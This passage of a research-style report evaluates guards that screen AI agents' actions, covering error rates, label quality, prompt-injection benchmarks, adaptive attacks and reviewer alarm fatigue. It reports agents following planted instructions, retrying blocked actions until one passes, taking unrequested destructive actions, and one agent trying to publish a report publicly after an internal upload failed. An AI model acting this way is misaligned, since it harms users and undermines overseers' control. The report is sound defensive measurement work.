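A confidence interval is also misleading if the developer has adjusted the guard to do well on the same cases used to calculate it. The test exposed gaps in Fokou's first set of rules, including a failure to protect files containing passwords. Fokou added rules for those files and 17 patterns for suspicious commands, and then reported that Parallax blocked 277 of the 280 attacks (98.9%). Fokou describes this as the normal lifecycle of a security policy. It is a normal way to maintain a guard, but it means the 98.9% partly measures how well the new rules cover the cases that prompted them.

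This problem also affects auto mode's 52 overeager actions, though less severely. Anthropic used them to tune the first stage and to compare inputs for the classifier. It rejected a version that included the agent's prose and tool results, partly because that version did worse on this set. With so few actions, a difference of two or three could decide which version looks best. The chosen version probably benefited from some luck, so its FNR on new overeager actions may be higher than 17%.

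A held-out test set, which the developers never see, avoids this. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks it had not shared. By Anthropic's account, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

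Across the shared and held-out attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-out comparison is better evidence of improvement, because the combined rate includes attacks Anthropic could tune the classifier against. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for either rate. Anthropic also warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

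### An outside test with a much higher miss rate

Ji and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 prompts. The prompts ask an agent to delete old branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. They vary in how specific they are, how many targets their wording could match, and how much damage a mistake would do.

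In one example, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The environment contains that job and several others with similar names, some belonging to other people. Fixed rules about the ticket, the owner and the environment determine which jobs the user has authorized the agent to cancel.

Ji and colleagues ran each prompt once with Claude Sonnet 4.6, in containers with simulated commands, and examined every action that changed something:

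| Task | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 15 | 17 | 6 | 51 |
| Delete stored files | 6 | 78 | 1 | 3 |
| Delete branches | 5 | 17 | 2 | 8 |
| Restart services | 1 | 3 | 13 | 27 |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 harmful actions, a false negative rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 19.8%. The 93 edits that skipped the classifier (36.8% of the 253 actions) account for 51 of the 115 misses.

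The 95% confidence interval for the false negative rate (FNR) is 73.8% to 87.4%. To calculate it, Ji and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole prompts instead of single actions, because actions from one session aren't independent. For example, when auto mode blocked a command to restart several services, the agent often tried to restart them one at a time, which added to the count of false blocks.

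This interval is far above the 9% to 30% for Anthropic's test, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Part of the difference arises because Anthropic's figure covers the classifier pipeline, while the 81.0% also includes edits that skip it. The FNR was 70.3% on the actions that the classifier judged, so the edits account for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two results.

The test environment probably made such edits unusually common. When the agent couldn't find the expected command for deleting stored files, it often edited a project file that recorded what was in storage, which the test counted as a deletion. In most real cloud storage, editing a local list wouldn't delete anything. But some teams keep the settings for live systems in project files, and for them the exemption is a real risk. Wu and colleagues kept the exemption in their later test of auto mode but replaced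 the classifier's model, so their result applies to another combination of exemption and model.

The two tests also labeled actions differently. Anthropic counted an action as harmful if an employee or a later reviewer objected to it. In AmPermBench, Claude Opus labeled each action by applying the fixed rules. A person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing all six disputed labels would lower the FNR only to 79.6%. But at that rate, about 30 of 253 labels would be wrong. If all 30 were harmless actions that the model had wrongly counted as misses, the FNR would still be 76%.

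Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the tasks. AmPermBench places authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, and 56% of the actions it produced were harmful. The mix of tasks also matters. Deleting stored files accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and the FNR would be 64% without that task. Ji and colleagues say their results shouldn't be compared directly with Anthropic's or extrapolated to ordinary use.

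Papers that cite the result can easily leave out that warning. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports Anthropic's 17% rate and then an outside rate "as high as 81%", without mentioning that the outside test used deliberately ambiguous tasks.

Ji and colleagues also compared auto mode with the same agent running without permission checks. The agent safely completed 42 tasks (32.8%) with auto mode and 38 (29.7%) without it. With only one run of each prompt, a difference of four tasks could easily be chance.

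### When the labels are wrong

Label errors distort a guard's measured TPR most when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a guard with auto mode's error rates judges 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and reviewers wrongly label 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. About 110 actions are then labeled harmful, of which 100 are harmless. The guard flags about eight of the ten harmful actions and almost none of the mislabeled ones, so its measured TPR is about 8% instead of 83%.

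Some tests, including Auto-review's, use users' approvals as labels, so users' mistakes become labeling errors. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Suppose users have approved 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the test labels them all harmless. A guard that denies 8 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones has a true FPR of 0.1%, but its measured FPR is 0.18%. If an improved version also denied the other two harmful requests, its measured FPR would rise to 0.2%.

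Other teams review only the actions that the guard flagged, so they can identify false alarms but not the harmful actions it missed. Suppose a guard flags 48 of 10,000 actions and reviewers confirm that eight were harmful. The team then checks a random 500 of the 9,952 allowed actions and finds nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the allowed actions, or about 60, could still be harmful. The guard's TPR could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 100%.

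A team can find misses more efficiently by checking the actions that the guard nearly blocked. Auto mode's first stage would flag about 850 of 10,000 ordinary calls, and the second stage would release about 810 of those. On Anthropic's overeager actions, the first stage missed 6.6% and the second stage released another 10.4%. If those rates hold, reviewing the 810 released calls would find about 60% of all misses. The team would still need a random sample of the 9,150 calls that the first stage didn't flag to estimate the remaining misses.

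Reviewers also have to decide whether to label the command or its result. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, describes a user who approves a command to commit changes to a repository where a script automatically adds every modified file to the commit. In 9 of 20 runs (95% interval 26% to 66%), the commit included an edit that the user had not meant to save. Wang planted the script for the test and doesn't claim that this happens as often in ordinary projects. Reviewers who read only the command would call it harmless, but they might not if they saw the result.

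The same command can also be permitted in one case and forbidden in another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of authorization changes. For example, an agent may issue a refund while an employee's delegation is active but not after the employee has revoked it. Each scenario has two permitted and two forbidden versions, so a guard that always blocks or always allows gets half wrong.

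Three security experts labeled the 200 versions independently and agreed on 186. They settled the other 14 by discussion, overturning the majority's label in three cases. Authorization labels can therefore be quite reliable when reviewers have a written policy and all the evidence.

However, reliable labels don't ensure that a result transfers to other cases. Safeguard, an open guard model from OpenAI, made no errors on the 160 versions in Jing and colleagues' test set. The rule of three puts its FPR on the 80 permitted ones below about 4%. But on a second set, made from public examples for two access-control systems, Safeguard wrongly denied 174 of 767 permitted requests, or 23%. In one case, it denied a user access to an expense she had submitted herself, because it didn't account for the permission she gained indirectly by submitting it.

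Jing and colleagues also found that a guard can block an operation because of a malfunction. They asked one small model for a structured review and often couldn't read its answer, which stopped the operation. The model denied only 22 of the 80 forbidden operations, but formatting errors stopped the other 58, so the TPR appeared to be 100%. Only 10 of the 80 permitted operations ran. When the researchers forced the model to use a valid format, it still stopped every forbidden operation in that run and allowed 71 of the permitted ones.

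Agreement is much lower when there is no written policy. For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three computer-science students whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse in each of 156 scenarios. The students were unanimous on 79, split two to one on 70, and gave three different answers on the other seven. A guard that disagrees with the majority on one of the 70 split scenarios is scored as wrong, even though one of the three students also disagreed with the majority and may have given the same answer as the guard.

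They disagreed even about actions that nobody had requested. Each of 12 pairs of scenarios differed only in whether the user had asked for the action, such as moving a meeting, or for something narrower, such as reviewing the calendar. The share of votes for acting fell from 81% when the user had requested the action to 53% when the request was narrower, and in 8 of the 12 narrower cases the majority still wanted the agent to act. All ten language models were far less willing to act in those cases. A guard's measured FNR and FPR would depend substantially on whether such actions count as harmful.

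A guard can also agree with the labels for the wrong reasons. After reading the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for risky words and phrases. The rule agreed with the students' majority label 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But 48 pairs of scenarios differ in one important feature, such as whether a deletion is permanent, and the rule changed its answer in just nine of them (19%). The models responded to the change in 46% to 71% of the pairs.

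## Attack success under defense and utility under attack

TPR and FPR describe a guard's verdicts on single actions. Users care more about whether the attacker succeeded and whether the agent finished the user's task. Those outcomes also depend on the agent, which may ignore an attack on its own or give up after a false block, so two guards with identical error rates can produce quite different results.

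### Scoring an attacked task

The usual outcome measures come from AgentDojo, the benchmark that supplied most of OpenAI's newer Guardrails test. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks and injection tasks. An injection task is a goal that an attacker pursues by planting instructions in data the agent will read. In the bank, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the planted instruction is to send the attacker as much money as possible. Pairing each of the bank's 16 user tasks with each of its 9 injection tasks gives 144 attacked cases, out of 629 across the four settings.

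After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether it paid the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because planted text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack. Targeted attack success is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and attack success under defense is the same share with a guard running. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without side effects from the attack.

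A small test shows how the measures fit together. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 32 AgentDojo tasks, once without an attack and twice with one. The model completed 27 of the 32 tasks without an attack, a benign utility of 84%. The 64 attacked runs divide as follows:

| | Attacker's goal achieved | Attacker's goal not achieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | 8 | 35 | 43 |
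| User's task not completed | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Total | 18 | 46 | 64 |

Attack success is 18 out of 64 runs, or 28%. Utility under attack is 35 out of 64, or 55%, excluding the eight runs in which the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes such runs, defining utility under attack as the share of all attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task. Under that definition, it would be 43 out of 64, or 67%.

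Neither measure is informative without the other. A guard that halted every attacked run at the first step would move all 64 runs into the bottom right cell, so attack success and utility under attack would both be zero. An incompetent agent can also look secure. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 were easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to do it.

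### Why attack success is not the miss rate

Attack success under defense can differ greatly from the guard's FNR. Suppose an agent follows planted instructions in 10% of attacked tasks, and its guard has a TPR of 80%. If the attack takes one action and a block ends it, attack success is 2%, a tenth of the guard's 20% FNR, because the agent itself resisted the attack in the other 90% of tasks.

Attack success depends on the number of actions, as misses over a session do. If the guard's errors are independent, attack success is 0.08% for an attack that needs three harmful actions, but 4.9% if one action is enough and a blocked agent tries up to three times.

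Tests of guards that judge actions show that the connection is loose. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) labeled 1,220 steps from AgentDojo runs, 352 of them harmful, and trained a guard called TS-Guard. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards, including its own, on the same steps, then ran an agent on AgentDojo with each guard in turn. The TPRs below are calculated from the accuracy and F1 scores that *StepGuard* reports for the labeled steps. The last two columns come from the live runs.

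| Guard | TPR on labeled steps | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.1% | 89.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 95% | 18.1% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, not trained as a guard | 62% | 12.3% | 93.0% |
| TS-Guard | 73% | 6.2% | 92.8% |
| StepGuard | 99% | 1.2% | 90.7% |

ShieldAgent recognized 95% of the harmful steps but reduced attack success by only about a quarter. Qwen3-4B, a general model, recognized 62% and halved attack success. If ShieldAgent had also recognized 95% of harmful steps in the live runs, and every block had ended the attack, attack success would have been about 1%.

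The agent may have kept trying after ShieldAgent blocked it, until an attempt got through. The labeled steps also came from older agents, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so ShieldAgent may have been worse at recognizing this agent's actions. ShieldAgent performed much better in a live test by Mou and colleagues, where GPT-4o was the agent and attack success fell from 56.2% to 1.4%.

Some guards may be especially vulnerable to repeated attempts. Zheng and colleagues measured how often each guard's verdict flipped and found that guards were less stable on the kind of action they judged less accurately. TS-Guard's verdicts flipped on 8.6% of unsafe examples and 0.7% of safe ones. An agent that proposes the same harmful action again is more likely to get it past a guard like that than past one that is consistently right.

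Robots provide a similar case. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, gave simulated household robots dangerous instructions, worded to get around the model's own refusals. They reported two rates for each guard. The bypass rate is the share of these episodes in which the guard never intervened, and the hazard success rate is the share that ended with the harm taking place in the simulator. With GPT-4o planning the robot's actions, the averages over five kinds of attack included:

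| Guard | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the instruction as text | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| RoboGuard, reading the plan | 82.1% | 23.9% |

RoboGuard let through twice as many attacks as Llama Guard, but the harm rates were nearly the same. The robot failed to do the damage in half of the attacks that got past Llama Guard.

With RoboGuard, the harm rate fell from 47.7% to 23.9%, a drop of about 24 percentage points. RoboGuard intervened in 18% of episodes, so its interventions can account for at most 18 of those points. The rest of the drop must have a different cause, such as variation between runs or a change in how the robot plans when the guard is attached. The drop in the harm rate therefore overstates the effect of the interventions.

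### A test of auto mode and Auto-review

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test the two commercial guards in July 2026. The testers ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. They counted an attack as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

| Agent | Attack success without the guard | Attack success with the guard |
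|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average for the latest Claude models | 0 of 720 for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

No attacks succeeded under auto mode, but almost none succeeded without a guard either. If the 0.09% success rate without a guard covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, repeating the attempts without a guard would produce zero successes about one time in seven, so the zeros are hardly any evidence that auto mode's classifier works.

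Auto-review reduced successful attacks against GPT-5.6 from 137 of 720 attempts to 42, a drop of about 69%. Even with Auto-review, attacks succeeded far more often against GPT-5.6 than against Claude without a guard. This difference mostly reflects the models' own resistance to attacks. Comparing the guards themselves would require running both with the same agent.

The difference between each pair of rates isn't due to one guard alone, either. Auto mode also has probes that scan web pages, files and tool outputs for planted instructions and warn Claude about them. Auto-review runs alongside Codex's sandbox, which may have stopped some attacks before they reached the reviewer.

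By the rule of three, 0 successes in 720 runs is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 0.4% if the runs are independent. But ten runs of the same scenario may well turn out the same way, and if only the 72 scenarios are independent, the limit is about 4%. GPT-5.6's 42 successes could likewise come from four scenarios in which the attack worked every time, plus two chance successes in other scenarios. Treating the scenarios as the sample gives a range of roughly 2% to 14% for GPT-5.6's true rate.

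The comparison has other limitations. The attackers had tuned their attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't tested, so none of the tested models faced attacks tuned on itself. Attacks tuned on an OpenAI model might have given a different gap. GPT-5.6 ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a lower one. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension, and Anthropic says the results should therefore be read as measuring the underlying model. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison in August, so the 5.83% may be out of date.

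### A filter that removes text

Attack success can also be low because the test uses the same attacks every time. Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses against AgentDojo's fixed attacks and then against adaptive attacks, which change based on what has worked against the defended agent. They ran one defense, PIGuard, on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model.

PIGuard splits the text that tools return into sentences and deletes the ones that look like planted instructions before the agent reads them. It does not examine what the agent then decides to do, so it is not an action guard.

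PIGuard reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks to 0%. But benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss of 20 of the 57 user tasks, because the filter also deletes harmless text that the agent needs. Adaptive attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases, a higher rate than the fixed attacks had against DeepSeek with no defense.

Some agents resist a fixed attack so well that it can't be used to compare defenses. With no defense in place, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases. The attack success rate was therefore close to zero under every defense that Ma and colleagues added, including some that did little to protect other models.

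Attack success also depends on how much the user leaves to the agent. "Change my address to" followed by the address specifies the whole task, while a request to do everything on a to-do list means the agent must get its actions from the list. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything and 54.2% of cases where the user had left the action itself open. Only 24 of the 389 cases left the action open, so the overall success rate of 28.0% is weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed against agents that mostly work through to-do lists.

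Ma and colleagues also tested defenses that restrict actions instead of deleting text. Progent, which derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request, reduced benign utility on AgentDojo by at most 7 points and kept adaptive attack success low. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, two models using Progent completed fewer than 7% of their benign tasks, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without it. The utility loss measured on one set of tasks may therefore not hold on another, even when the attack results do. ROPE, another defense that checks actions, avoided most of this loss, although several of its developers also wrote *AutoDojo*.

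### Tasks lost to false blocks

StepGuard's headline result is a 77% reduction in attack success with a 2.8-point loss of utility, both averaged over AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Utility rose by one point on AgentDojo and fell from 73.3% to 66.7% on AgentDyn.

The average leaves out a third test, AgentHarm, in which the user's own request may be harmful. On AgentHarm, StepGuard reduced the score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but it also reduced the agent's completion of harmless tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%. With the other guards, completion of harmless tasks fell nearly in proportion to the guard's false alarms. The FPRs below are again calculated from published accuracy and F1 scores, here on 416 labeled steps from AgentHarm runs.

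| Guard | FPR on labeled steps | Harmless tasks completed | Malicious-action score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.9% | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9% | 67.3% | 14.0 |
| TS-Guard | 24% | 58.4% | 5.4 |
| StepGuard | 31% | 52.8% | 3.4 |
| ShieldAgent | 88% | 18.7% | 1.3 |

Agents completed fewer harmless tasks under guards that let fewer malicious actions through. The guards may therefore differ more in how strict they are than in how well they tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

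A small change in FPR can have a larger effect on tasks because the guard checks several calls per task (about four on AgentDojo). Zheng and colleagues compared StepGuard with a version trained without their correction for lopsided errors. On labeled examples, the correction lowered the FPR from 24.7% to 21.6% and the TPR by about two points. In the live tests, benign utility rose by 5.4 points on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, while attack success rose by 0.3 points on each.

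Wang and colleagues' robot benchmark also measures false positives separately from task completion. It defines a false positive as a safe instruction that the guard intercepts, and counts how many safe tasks the robot completes. If every interception ended the task and fell on tasks at random, a robot that completes 80% of its tasks without a guard would complete 72% under a guard with an FPR of 10%. Some of the guards instead report the problem to the planner, which can then look for a safe way to do the task. Their false positives may stop fewer tasks from being completed, but replanning takes time and can produce another unsafe plan. None of the six guards tested was best on all three of defense, usability and speed.

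### Recovery after a block

What a false block costs therefore depends on what the agent does next. Mou and colleagues compared two ways of responding to an alarm. The first stops the run. The second returns the guard's explanation to the agent and lets it continue. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo:

| Response to an alarm | Attack success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
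| Stop the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Explain and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Both versions used TS-Guard to judge actions, and attack success was almost the same. But the agent completed twice as many of the user's tasks when it could continue as when the run was stopped, and many more than it had without a guard. An unguarded agent often abandoned the user's task for the attacker's, but with the guard's explanation it returned to the user's task. The version that stops the run also filtered its inputs separately, which may have caused some of the lost tasks, so the difference may not come entirely from letting the agent continue.

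Attack success depends on the guard's explanation as well as on whether the agent can continue. In another of their tests, with a smaller agent, attack success was 7% when the agent received TS-Guard's whole analysis and 26% when it received only the same guard's safety rating. An agent that doesn't know why an action was wrong is apparently more likely to keep doing what the attacker wants.

Explanations don't make a guard useful if it is usually wrong, though. When Mou and colleagues replaced TS-Guard with ShieldAgent, attack success stayed at 1.4% but the agent completed only 24.9% of user tasks. Their results imply that ShieldAgent flagged 54% of the harmless steps in the labeled AgentDojo data, while TS-Guard flagged 7%. Once planted instructions had appeared in a run, many guards tended to flag any step, harmful or not. GPT-4o, used as a guard, flagged all the harmful steps and 62%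 of the harmless ones.

Auto mode and Auto-review also let the agent continue after a denial. OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable route after more than half of Auto-review's denials, as it did after four of the seven in the snapshot described earlier. That share includes correct denials, after which the agent should look for a safer route, so it is not a recovery rate for false blocks. Finding a route also doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the task.

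The recovery rate makes a large difference in long sessions. With auto mode's reported FPR of 0.4% and 100 judged calls, about a third of sessions contain a false block. If the agent fails to recover in half of those sessions, the guard ruins about 16% of all sessions. If it fails in a tenth of them, the guard ruins about 3%. A benchmark that runs the whole agent measures this effect, but only for tasks as long as its own, and AgentDojo's are short.

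Recovery is also risky, because an agent that can't proceed may try something more harmful. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt. A false block on the first upload could have led Claude to do the same thing, and the user would then have depended on the guard to stop a harmful action that the guard's own error had caused.

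A guard can block a legitimate task without preventing any harm, even when it correctly detects an attack. Mayoral-Vilches hid instructions in 165 documents containing facts the user had asked for. Without a guard, Qwen3.5-4B extracted the facts from every document and never made an additional tool call. With a guard that refused to continue whenever it detected planted instructions, the model completed 144 of the tasks. In the other 21, the guard correctly detected attacks that the model would have ignored.

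### When few tasks contain an attack

Benchmarks contain far more attacks than ordinary work does, which distorts the balance between security and utility just as a high base rate inflates precision. For example, Mayoral-Vilches ran his own small cybersecurity model as an agent on the 32 AgentDojo tasks, with several guards that examined tool outputs and any proposed action that would change something. One guard used the model to score each case without generating text, a slower one had the model write out an answer, and a third matched fixed text patterns.

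| Guard | Attack success | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 64 | 23 of 32 |
| Fast guard | 4 of 64 | 13 of 32 |
| Slow guard | 2 of 64 | 22 of 32 |

The pattern guard stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks with the guard, compared with 42 without it. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that a low attack success rate can hide lost utility.

In the benchmark, two of every three runs contain an attack. The fast guard prevented 12 attacks but kept 10 benign tasks from being completed. Suppose instead that one task in 1,000 contains an attack. This frequency is a share of tasks, unlike the base rate π. Of 10,000 tasks, 10 contain an attack and 9,990 don't. The fast guard lowers attack success by 12/64, or about 19 percentage points, so it prevents about two attacks. It lowers benign utility by 10/32, or about 31 percentage points, so about 3,100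 fewer benign tasks are completed.

The same calculation works for other guards:

| Guard and test | Completions lost per 10,000 tasks | Attacks prevented | Completions lost per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast guard, AgentDojo | 3,120 | 1.9 | 1,670 |
| Slow guard, AgentDojo | 310 | 2.2 | 140 |
| StepGuard, AgentDyn | 660 | 1.2 | 550 |
| PIGuard on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, fixed attacks | 3,510 | under 0.8 | over 4,200 |

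These figures are rough because they rest on only 32 tasks. The fast guard's true loss of completions could plausibly be 50% smaller or 50% larger than measured, and the slow guard's single lost task could easily be due to chance. But even at half the measured loss, the fast guard would lose more than 800 completions for each attack it prevented.

The number of completions lost per attack prevented depends heavily on how common attacks are. If a share q of tasks contains an attack, it is

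(1 − q) / q × loss in benign utility / reduction in attack success.

For the fast guard, the second fraction is about 1.7. If one task in 20 contained an attack, as might happen with an agent that answers email from strangers, the agent would lose about 32 completions for each attack the guard prevented, instead of 1,670. A team could reasonably use the fast guard for that agent and reject it for one that only edits the company's own code.

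Whether a guard is worth using also depends on how much harm an attack would do. If a person needs five minutes to finish each task the guard ruins, and one task in 1,000 contains an attack, the fast guard adds about 140 hours of work for each attack it prevents, and the slow guard adds about 12. Either amount might be acceptable to prevent an attack that would empty a bank account, but not one that would send a stray calendar invitation. Once a team knows how utility changes with a guard's threshold, it can use the same comparison to set the threshold.

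When only 10 in 10,000 tasks are attacked, utility under attack has little effect on the total number of tasks completed. GPT-4o's completion rate on attacked tasks was 16 points higher when it was allowed to continue after an alarm than when it had no guard. Across the 10,000 tasks, that gain adds one or two completions, while losing one point of benign utility removes about 100.

AgentDojo can barely detect a one-point loss in benign utility, since each of its 97 user tasks accounts for slightly more than one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 89%, a team comparing separate sets of tasks would need about 15,000 runs with the guard and as many without it. Running the same tasks both ways would probably still take thousands. Evaluating a guard for ordinary use therefore requires many more harmless tasks than attacks, whereas AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 attacked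 cases.

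## What frequent alarms do to human reviewers

A guard that asks a person to approve suspicious actions works only if the person reads the prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action, someone who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time. Spending ten seconds on each prompt would take nearly three hours per harmful action found. People therefore tend to read less and approve harmful actions along with the rest. This decline in attention when nearly all alarms or approval prompts are needless is called alarm fatigue.

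*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that asks for approval more often can be less safe. A reviewer who gets five prompts reads each one carefully, but after hundreds of harmless ones the same reviewer clicks "approve" out of habit. The share of harmful actions stopped is the guard's TPR multiplied by the share of flagged harmful actions that the reviewer rejects. If a guard flags 90% of harmful actions and a tired reviewer rejects 5% of those, only 4.5% are stopped. If a guard flags 60% but asks rarely enough that the reviewer rejects 17% of those, about 10% are stopped. The guards are hypothetical, but 17% and 5% are roughly the rates Anthropic measured early and late in sessions, in a study discussed below.

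### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in tasks modeled on baggage screening. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool in cluttered images of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed the tool much more often when few images contained one. According to a summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

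Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had specialists read the same mammograms in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers when cancer was as rare as in ordinary screening, but 12% when it was common. The cancers were the same in both settings, so their difficulty can't explain the gap.

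The effect can be larger for the rarest targets. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The common and rare targets were different objects, though, so some may have been harder to recognize.

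One explanation is that people raise their threshold for reporting a target, much as a developer might raise a guard's threshold for flagging an action. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people answer "absent" faster, look at fewer objects in each image, and have lower hit and false-alarm rates. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compares searches in which 10% or 50% of trials contained a target, and attributes most of the misses to drifting attention instead.

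The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce it, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports more success from scattering known targets with feedback among the ordinary trials, but the benefit depended on how often the probes contained the matching target. A team that plants test prompts to keep its reviewers alert might therefore mainly improve their detection of the kinds of harm it plants.

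These experiments are only indirect evidence about approval prompts. A screener searches for an object in a cluttered image, while a developer reads a command and decides whether it fits the request. Developers may also know things that a screener doesn't, such as which files they still need.

### False alarms in security operations centers

Security operations centers are a closer comparison, because their analysts investigate alarms that software has raised. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people at seven centers. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and 2 disagreed. The 99% in the title is one interviewed analyst's estimate. One survey respondent gave a matching figure of 1 real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, but another reported 50 in every 200.

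The interviewees attributed most of these alarms to "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects a pattern that has a legitimate explanation. One company sold a product called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because the same words are a command to delete data. The analysts couldn't turn the alarm off because it might also detect a real attack.

Manual approval in a coding agent triggers on harmless commands by design. The user must approve every command of certain types, whether or not anything suggests that a particular one is harmful. A prompt may therefore work as intended and still give the user no reason to look closely.

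Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they lose respect for alarms that come without an explanation of what triggered them. Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Earlier false alarms may have made the Minneapolis team skeptical, but one incident isn't enough to establish that.

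Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) noted in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* that research on excessive alerts had been mostly qualitative. They collected 115 million alerts from one center over four years but didn't measure how many real attacks analysts missed, so the study can't show how much a higher false-alarm rate lowers detection.

### How developers handle approval prompts

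Developers describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those surveyed, 107 answered questions about permission prompts. About 48% said they read the prompts carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

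But 77% of the respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Skimming the rest saves limited attention but can miss dangerous commands that look harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and using the internet. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that chance could easily produce.

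Developers who knew about the risks didn't review more carefully than others either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. All these answers are self-reported, and approving without close review isn't always careless. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where a mistake would do less damage.

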